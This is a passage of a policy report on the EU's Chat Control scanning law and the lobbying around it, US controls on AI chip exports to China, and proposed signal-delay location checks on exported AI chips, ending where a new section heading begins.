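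The evidence of a police motive comes from a July 2022 meeting between Europol's director and the head of the Commission's home affairs department. Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini obtained the minutes under freedom of information law and reported on them in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (2023). Europol asked for all the data that scanning would produce, with no filtering by the EU Centre, arguing that "even an innocent image might contain information" of use to the police. It also wanted good data to train algorithms, and proposed extending detection to "other crime areas" that it said would benefit. The Commission's official "signalled understanding for the additional wishes" but advised Europol to be realistic, "given the many sensitivities around the proposal".

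These minutes are unusually good evidence because the officials were not speaking to the public. They show that Europol wanted the system for more than child protection, and that the Commission's official objected to the request on political grounds, not to its substance. They do not show that Europol's wishes led to the proposal, which the Commission had published two months earlier. Europol has not obtained the extension, and the law under negotiation in 2026 still concerned only child sexual abuse. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, and others feared that scanning would later be extended to other crimes, as American search powers had spread from terrorism to drug cases. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson expected that no lawmaker would oppose such an extension after the next terrorist attack.

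Europol replied that the Commission was right to consult it on how it would work with the EU Centre, and that it must receive relevant information to protect citizens from serious crime, including child abuse. It told Computer Weekly, when addressing its contacts with Thorn, that it had not considered using any of Thorn's AI models.

### How the Commission and the charities replied

Johansson answered the newsrooms in a letter to Parliament in October 2023, which Reuter and Meister published in full in *EU-Innenkommissarin Johansson weist Lobby-Vorwürfe zurück*. She denied any wrongdoing and wrote that the reporters had presented public information as revelations and normal consultation as a conspiracy. She said the Commission had spent two years consulting privacy groups, companies, academics and national authorities as well as children's organisations. She wrote that the proposal favoured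 no particular technology, that detection tools had existed for years and no single organisation had a monopoly on them, and that new obligations would bring more competition among suppliers. She argued that children would benefit from the law, while abusers, and possibly big technology companies, would benefit from its defeat. Those companies, she added, spent more than €100 million a year on influencing EU digital policy, far more than children's charities could afford.

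This is a fair answer to the charge that the Commission wrote the law for Thorn, but Johansson did not mention Europol's requests in her letter. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, disputed her account of the consultation and said that she had refused three times to meet it. Both accounts may be true, since Johansson claimed only that her departments had talked to privacy organisations. The Commission also objected to claims that the law would bring general scanning, and stressed that a detection order was a last resort for services that had failed to reduce the risk in other ways.

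The charities mainly replied that their opponents ignored the victims. WeProtect argues that each image is a crime-scene photograph and that anyone who shares it violates the child again, so scanning protects privacy too. Smith (2025), head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps find and remove such images, complained in *Online child sexual abuse* that the slogan "Chat Control" had dominated the debate and confused "reasonable and trusted safety measures" with surveillance. The foundation pointed out that hash matching works, protects privacy and is already in use. Thorn said that its sole purpose was to fight this crime and that it made no profit from its work. The Oak Foundation said it supported groups seeking new policies where these could set a precedent for other governments.

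The foundation's argument is strong for matching known images on services without end-to-end encryption, which companies had done for years with little public protest. It is much weaker for classifiers that estimate whether new images are abusive and for scanners on encrypted phones, both of which the Commission's proposal covered.

### From compulsory scanning to voluntary scanning

In 2023, Parliament adopted a position that allowed compulsory detection only as a last resort, with a judge's approval, and against particular people or groups when there was reason to suspect them. The Council, where the EU's governments negotiate, took two years longer. Seven countries chaired it in turn without reaching an agreement, according to EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026). A draft from early 2025 ruled out any duty to decrypt messages or to scan them in a "generalised and indiscriminate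 manner" (Council of the EU, 2025). Denmark secured a deal that November by dropping compulsory detection. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* notes that the Council kept the EU Centre and the duties to assess and reduce risk, and TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that it also kept voluntary scanning.

According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, governments by then wanted to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to make them scan suspects. Voluntary scanning reaches many more people, although it sounds gentler. Entuc (2026) doubts that it is really voluntary, because companies face commercial and political pressure to scan.

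Voluntary scanning still needed its temporary exemption, which the EU had extended to April 2026. On 26 March Parliament voted 311 to 228 against another extension, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director had expressed grave concern. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they continued scanning anyway. In July Parliament accepted a new exemption that excludes end-to-end encrypted services, and governments approved it by 25 votes to one with one abstention, according to Kiorri (2026). It runs until 3 April 2028. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that from February 2027 companies using the exemption must publish their number of hits, error rates and false positives. Outsiders will then have real figures to use instead of hypothetical ones.

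Negotiators on the permanent law have provisionally excluded encrypted messages as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community. If that exclusion survives into the final text, it removes the main reason for client-side scanning. The negotiators have not agreed on whose unencrypted messages companies may scan. Ireland, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2026, said in October that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Alexandersson writes that some governments might accept lesser safeguards, such as scanning plans and reviews after the fact.

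At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German cable of 18 November summarised in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). France described the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament. Ireland found the negotiators too rigid and planned to bring in the leaders of Parliament's political groups, which Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, interprets as a way around the negotiators. Breyer (2026), a former Pirate Party member of Parliament and one of the proposal's fiercest opponents, says in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The talks were due to end on 8 December, but Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*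 that important points were still open on 2 December.

### What the dispute did to the child-protection groups

Johansson's letter accused the newsrooms of "undermining the legitimacy of these survivor groups". The accusation has some merit, because the reporting grouped abuse survivors with software sellers and police agencies, and readers could easily conclude that all of them were a front. But the Commission did a good deal to invite the suspicion by withholding documents on its dealings with Thorn, partly because Thorn had said that disclosure would harm its commercial interests. heise online's *Chat control & Kutcher* reports that the European Ombudsman "deeply" regretted the refusal. The Ombudsman also found maladministration at Europol, which had let an official who worked on detection software move to Thorn without restrictions. After a complaint from Breyer, Europol promised stricter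 rules.

The dispute split the child-protection movement. The German Child Protection Association called reliance on purely technical solutions "a fatal mistake" and said scanning private messages would deeply interfere with the rights of children too. Arda Gerkens ran Offlimits, Europe's oldest hotline for reporting abuse, until 2023. She said Johansson had visited Silicon Valley but never accepted an invitation to the hotline, and she thought the proposal was too heavily influenced by "companies pretending to be NGOs".

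It is hard to say whether this reduced public trust in the charities, or by how much. For more than three months in 2026, they did lose the legal basis for scanning that had existed before the proposal. The immediate cause was a disagreement about scope, and Parliament might have insisted on limits even if Thorn had never hired a lobbyist. Thorn warned that a replacement would probably take 12 to 18 months, but it took less than four once encrypted messages were excluded.

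## US controls on exporting AI chips to China

The US government was already restricting China's access to advanced computing when people in the AI safety community began to argue that control over chips could make AI safer. This is almost the reverse of what happened in Europe, where children's charities campaigned for a scanning law and Europol then asked for a wider one. By 2022 both the government's arguments and the safety arguments supported limits on selling AI chips to China. Since 2025 the government has shown several times what it will accept in return for relaxing those limits.

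### Why some safety advocates wanted limits on chips

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the fullest case for governing AI through control of these chips. It argues that officials can detect large clusters of chips, count the chips and deny them to particular buyers, and that a handful of governments could control the supply because so few companies make them. It also warns that crude controls could invade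 privacy and concentrate power.

AI safety advocates hoped to use control over chips in two ways. With fewer chips, developers would train large models more slowly, giving researchers more time to learn how to make them safe. Inspectors could also count chips to verify an AI treaty, much as they track enriched uranium under nuclear agreements. Neither plan singled out China, because slowing AI down would require limiting American companies, which had most of the chips, and a treaty would need China's consent.

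According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay attacking the policy that followed, concern about misuse in general turned into concern about China in 2021 and 2022. The advocates who made this shift argued on safety grounds that if the leading developers were well ahead, they could stop to examine a dangerous model without being overtaken. The essay's main example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In late 2024 he argued for limiting access to chips and chipmaking equipment so that democracies would stay ahead of autocracies.

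### What the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most American export controls, announced that anyone selling certain chips to China would need a licence, which it would normally refuse. The rule covered chips that met two thresholds. The first was for processing performance. A chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, had to be at least 4,800. The second was for how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives that threshold as 600 gigabytes a second. Both matter for training, because thousands of chips have to work on the same model at once.

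Nvidia's A100 only just exceeded the limits. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, with the same processor but a slower connection. It later did the same with its next generation of chips.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new rule relied on a more precisely defined score called total processing performance, and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. The rule did not cover some high-end gaming chips. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

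| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Above 2022 limits | Above 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

For about seven months in 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, whose processing score was more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which startled American investors in early 2025, on about 2,000 H800s. The H20 was much weaker for training, but its fast memory made it good at running already trained models.

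The 2022 rule also covered the equipment for making chips, and it stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced ones. These restrictions took effect first, on 7 and 12 October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They may have mattered more in the long run than the limits on chip exports, because China would try to make the chips it could not buy.

### The reasons officials gave

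Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The US had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He cited the sanctions on Russia, which had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, as evidence that export controls could harm adversaries as well as prevent sales.

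The official case for the rule was also military. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau said it wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce advanced chips for military use, and mentioned China's rapid progress with supercomputers. Wiley's *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2022) also lists weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among the reasons for the rule. In his speech, Sullivan did not mention AI systems that escape control or cause accidents. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he described competition with China as a defining feature of modern geopolitics and a guiding concern from the start.

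The 2022 rule is a poor example of co-optation in the strict sense. A government co-opts an argument by using it in public, but US officials openly gave competitive and military reasons for this rule. Its design is consistent with those reasons. It limits chips by performance, as a safety rule might, but only for certain buyers, and it placed no new safety duties on American companies training models of any size.

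### Whether CSET steered the policy

Some critics think the safety argument was behind the policy anyway. In 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* repeated the socialist magazine's May 2023 charge that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, appeared to have "carefully directed" the October 2022 rules. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Open Philanthropy came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many of the movement's supporters are longtermists, who think the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously.

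The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Three of its staff joined the White House in 2021: Jason Matheny, its founding director; Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, who led technology policy at the National Security Council; and Saif Khan, who had written CSET's main studies of the chip supply chain. They had argued in print for using export controls to preserve an American advantage. The Cairo Review says that former CSET staff "heavily influenced" the thinking of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

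The critics infer the rest. They show that people with certain views held relevant jobs, but not that those people persuaded anyone or that their former funder had asked them to. Some details also don't fit the critics' account well. Matheny left the White House in July 2022, three months before the rule. Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, had argued in 2020 that democracies should withhold chipmaking equipment so that China would have to keep buying its best chips from them. The 2022 rule restricted the equipment, as they had recommended, but it also cut off the chips.

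The military and trade motives are also older than CSET. In 2015 the Obama administration refused to let Intel supply processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed China was using such machines for nuclear weapons research. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for today's controls, in 2018. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American tools. The October 2022 rule extended these policies, and officials could have arrived at it without knowing about longtermism.

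CSET's alumni probably affected the details of the controls. Few people in Washington knew which machines and kinds of chip China could not replace, and several of those who did had worked at CSET. The rules probably came sooner and were better targeted because of them, but that is much less than directing the policy. Their influence resembles what Selznick found at the Tennessee Valley Authority, where outsiders brought into the agency changed parts of its programme but not its main purpose.

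### From a worldwide licensing system to a share of the sales

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued its broadest rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely, barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 top chips each. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, a type of control that returned in 2026 with the order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

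Of all the chip rules, this one came closest to what safety advocates had described. It would have given the US government information about where large clusters were being built around the world and required good security from anyone hosting them. It was also the first rule to be withdrawn, when President Trump's administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to allow them again, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD promised the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Trump told reporters that the administration had first asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated it down. Nvidia sold few H20s, because the Chinese government told companies there to avoid them.

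In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The H200's processing score is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the limit set in 2023. In January the bureau began to consider applications one by one, subject to security conditions, and Washington later approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government instead charged a 25% import tariff when the chips arrived in the United States from Taiwan, before they went on to China.

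Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It stopped shipping them in November and did not explain why.

### What the sales show about purpose

When the US government collects a quarter of a chip's price, the chip remains just as useful to an adversary's army, or to a careless company that could use it to build a dangerous model. If officials believed the 2022 reasons for export controls still applied to the H200, they allowed the sale of a chip they considered dangerous; otherwise, they had no need to impose a special charge.

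A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion comes to $600 million, about what the federal government collects in an hour, so raising money is very unlikely to have been the aim. Two other explanations are more plausible.

One argument for selling the chips rests on a different theory of how to stay ahead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. Huang had argued for years that abandoning the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he started from the premise that America must win the global AI competition and argued that the world's AI should run on American technology. Sullivan also wanted America to win,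 but drew the opposite conclusion about chips. A government trying to stay ahead can therefore switch from a ban one year to sales the next more easily than one trying to slow dangerous development, because its choice depends on who last made the case for which works better.

The other explanation is trade diplomacy, and the evidence for it is quite direct. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and adding, "We're having a very good relationship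 with China right now." The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, though it relies on three unnamed people. Trump's public remark conflicts with the official view that these controls are purely a matter of national security.

The best test of an implementer's priorities is what it does when two aims conflict. In those cases, the administration at least sometimes put good relations with Beijing and Nvidia's access to the Chinese market ahead of the controls, though it kept the ban on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Its choices are weak evidence about the officials of 2022, who belonged to a different administration and never offered to sell an exemption.

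### The rules and bills of late 2026

The US tightened the policy again in November, in large part because of a scandal. Huang resigned amid scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, though Nvidia later reinstated him. On 16 November, days after the resignation, the bureau published a 132-page rule aimed at a gap in the older rules. Chinese companies that could not import chips could still rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and use them over the internet.

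Under the new rule, data centres abroad must identify their customers and whoever owns or controls them, and exporters need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the rule with growing concern that AI could help people hack computers or design biological weapons. The text Johnson quotes is aimed more narrowly at keeping companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. A company headquartered elsewhere could still train a model with the same abilities on the same machines.

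The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the administration's current term for AI. The bureau also wrote that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their rules, and this one came out a few days after Bessent publicly criticised the department.

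Congress has been less willing than the president to make exceptions. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls during Xi's visit in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026), but the main sponsor of the toughest bill is a Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana. In July Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the act and two related bills to the final version. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

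As they stood in early December, the three bills would do the following:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.
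- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

None of these measures had become law by 5 December. They are also milder than they sound. They would still allow H200 exports to China case by case, although the 2023 rule had blocked them, and a proposed ban on servicing ASML's restricted machines became a permission requirement during negotiations. Banks said that Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill, which Congress dropped from the previous year's defence package. Beijing denounced the new measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

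The investigation of the Commerce Department also continues. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). At Huang's hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had spent years putting national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

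### What the controls did to China's supply of chips

The controls have hurt DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it liked. Liang is the better source, because he had nothing to gain from praising the controls, while Clark's company competes with DeepSeek and benefits from them.

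Smugglers also evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its best chips there, but Huang conceded to senators on 3 December 2026 that it was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025, about a year after the US government began investigating Megaspeed. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion.

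By late 2026, the Chinese government was keeping more H200 chips from Chinese companies than the US government was. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports, while several of its biggest internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The companies wanted more, but their government was willing to leave them short to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

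Whether this succeeds depends on how fast Chinese factories improve. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose processor was made in a Chinese factory using a fairly advanced method. But in June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong. Limits on chipmaking machinery probably explain much of the shortfall, but they are far from complete, since ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

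China's wish to make its own chips was official policy by 2015, seven years before the first US controls, so the controls did not create it. They did change what private companies wanted. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had good reason to buy from Nvidia and little reason to help Huawei. Once the American supply could stop at any time, it became sensible to buy a worse Chinese chip, and Huawei gained customers it would have struggled to win on quality.

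### Time for safety, or trust for an agreement

People who defend the controls on safety grounds say that China's developers train fewer and smaller models than they otherwise would. They argue that this gives American developers more time and reduces the pressure to cut corners. A wide American lead might also persuade China to negotiate. In the 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies could put its adversaries "in a position where they are better off taking the same bargain" as everyone else.

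The argument that export controls buy time for safety depends on someone using that time for safety. The chip rules don't require American companies to slow down, test more or publish anything, and those companies are racing one another as well as China. If the controls delay Chinese models by a year and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use that year to compete harder with one another, the delay does very little for safety. The argument would be much stronger if the controls came with such requirements for American companies. A narrower version holds up better. Having fewer companies at the frontier means fewer places where a serious mistake could happen and fewer parties to any agreement, even if none of the companies slows down.

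The Cairo Review makes the most sustained case on the other side. It argues that American officials have come to believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and that China's leaders know they believe this. Each country therefore has reason to fear that the other is close, and perhaps to sabotage or attack its data centres. In the essay's account, this also makes conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best chips, a greater danger. The essay also argues that worldwide safety rules can't work without China, and that US policy has blocked progress towards them.

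Some of the essay's claims go further than the evidence. It says China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army, but an army can use a model built by a civilian company. It also says the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and damaged Nvidia, among others, but Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world during those years.

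The claim that the controls blocked cooperation matters most for safety, and the record is mixed. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, about two weeks after the second round of chip rules. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach had been to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition", and he thought this could survive even very powerful AI. The Cairo Review itself describes China presenting its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025. The two governments kept talking despite the controls, but none of these talks produced a limit on AI development that either side could check, so they are weak evidence of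 how much trust remains.

A more serious worry is that the controls remove one reason for China not to attack Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would have hurt China badly. Under the controls, China has less to lose. This probably won't determine whether China attacks, since its claim to the island is much older than AI.

The controls may also erode the concentrated supply that made chips attractive to safety advocates. Inspectors could count chips because a few companies in friendly countries made nearly all of them. If China builds its own complete supply chain, it will have less need to accept limits in exchange for American chips, and outsiders will find it harder to know how many chips it has. That would take years, and the controls on machinery are meant to delay it. Meanwhile, the United States has already traded away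 part of its bargaining power by allowing sales of the H200 in return for security conditions on the buyers, a 25% tariff and a calmer trade relationship. The published terms include no conditions on how Chinese companies test or release their models.

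## Location checks built into AI chips

The Chip Security Act draws more on AI safety research than the other two chip bills before Congress in December 2026. It would make the Commerce Department require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Researchers had proposed similar checks so that countries could trust one another to keep an AI treaty, and under such a treaty the checks would apply to American chips too.

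### Why a treaty would need to find the chips

A limit on the size of models anyone may train does little if a country can break it in secret. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University proposed a way to check compliance. Chips would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights of the model they were training. Inspectors would later collect a random sample of chips and read the fingerprints. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched and that the developer had followed the rules.

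Sampling keeps inspections manageable. If 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, and a company could keep others in an undeclared building. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track who owned the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes watching for any attempt to move chips to undeclared sites, for instance with cameras in declared data centres and storage facilities.

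Later proposals put more of the checking inside the chip and came closer to the US government's purposes. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed on-chip mechanisms for managing national security risks, including by enforcing export controls. The same year, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of how to locate chips by signal delay. Researchers were proposing location checks for export enforcement a year before Congress took up the idea, which weakens any complaint that the government stole it from them.

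### How a signal's delay shows where a chip is

The check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key that the owner cannot read. Advanced AI chips already have one.
2. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
4. The server confirms the signature, stops the clock and calculates how far away the chip could be.

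The number is new each time, so a recorded answer is useless, and only the chip has the key, so another device cannot answer for it.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much nearer, since cables bend and both the network and the chip add delays. With several servers, each measurement gives a circle around one server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

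How much a fast reply proves depends on the server's distance from China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a Singapore server over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply would rule out anywhere in China. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not, because Guangzhou is only about 800 km away. The Chinese border is some 140 km from Hanoi, so the reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip had not crossed it.

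Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking chips' locations using many servers placed near countries with a high risk of smuggling. It estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A rudimentary version already exists for Nvidia's H100. At best, the method locates a chip to within about 20 miles, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

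A smuggler can delay a chip's replies, but that only makes the chip look farther away. It is more useful to send the replies over a fast private line, which makes the chip look nearer than it is if the checker estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. A smuggler could also take over a landmark server and falsify the times. A chip can't reply until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so the check can't detect theft from a warehouse.

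In-person inspections have problems too. A 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that serial numbers were put on dummy servers to fool inspectors and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Dummy servers could not have passed a location check that requires the chip to sign a random number.

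Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or what for. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Because it doesn't show how chips are used, the check also cannot show whether anyone has broken a limit on training. It only helps inspectors find the chips they need to examine.

A location check also leaves the chip working as before. A remote shut-off would have to make the chip obey an outside order or stop when its permission expired. The two are technically separate, but people often propose them together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator could locate chips and then "take policy actions based on a chip's location". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, planned a bill in 2025 to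 track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Freight News.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered.

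The bill's sponsors wanted to stop chip smuggling to China and increase chip sales elsewhere. A document published by Senator Tom Cotton's office says the bill would "open new markets" and that American technology must underlie the world's computing. In February 2026 GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology and stood to profit from the bill, co-published a paper urging Congress to pass it.

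The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, supported the Act out of concern about AI safety. It argued that the Act would make America more competitive, since American companies could export more chips if officials could see where the chips went. This may have been good lobbying, but it is an odd argument from people worried about the pace of AI, because more exports mean more computing power in the world.

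The House Foreign Affairs Committee weakened the bill before passing it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original. The deadlines for the first security measures and for rules on reporting failed checks both doubled to a year. A study of stronger measures was now due after two years instead of one, and the department "may" require them afterwards, where the original had "shall". Signal-delay checks became one of several options, which included periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who wants an AI treaty, objects that such inspections give a company time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

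That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, still objected to the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

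While the Act was still waiting to pass with the annual defence bill, Foster had a stricter law in mind for 2027. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified them. Foster proposed this kind of shut-off before the location checks had begun.

### China's regulator and Nvidia

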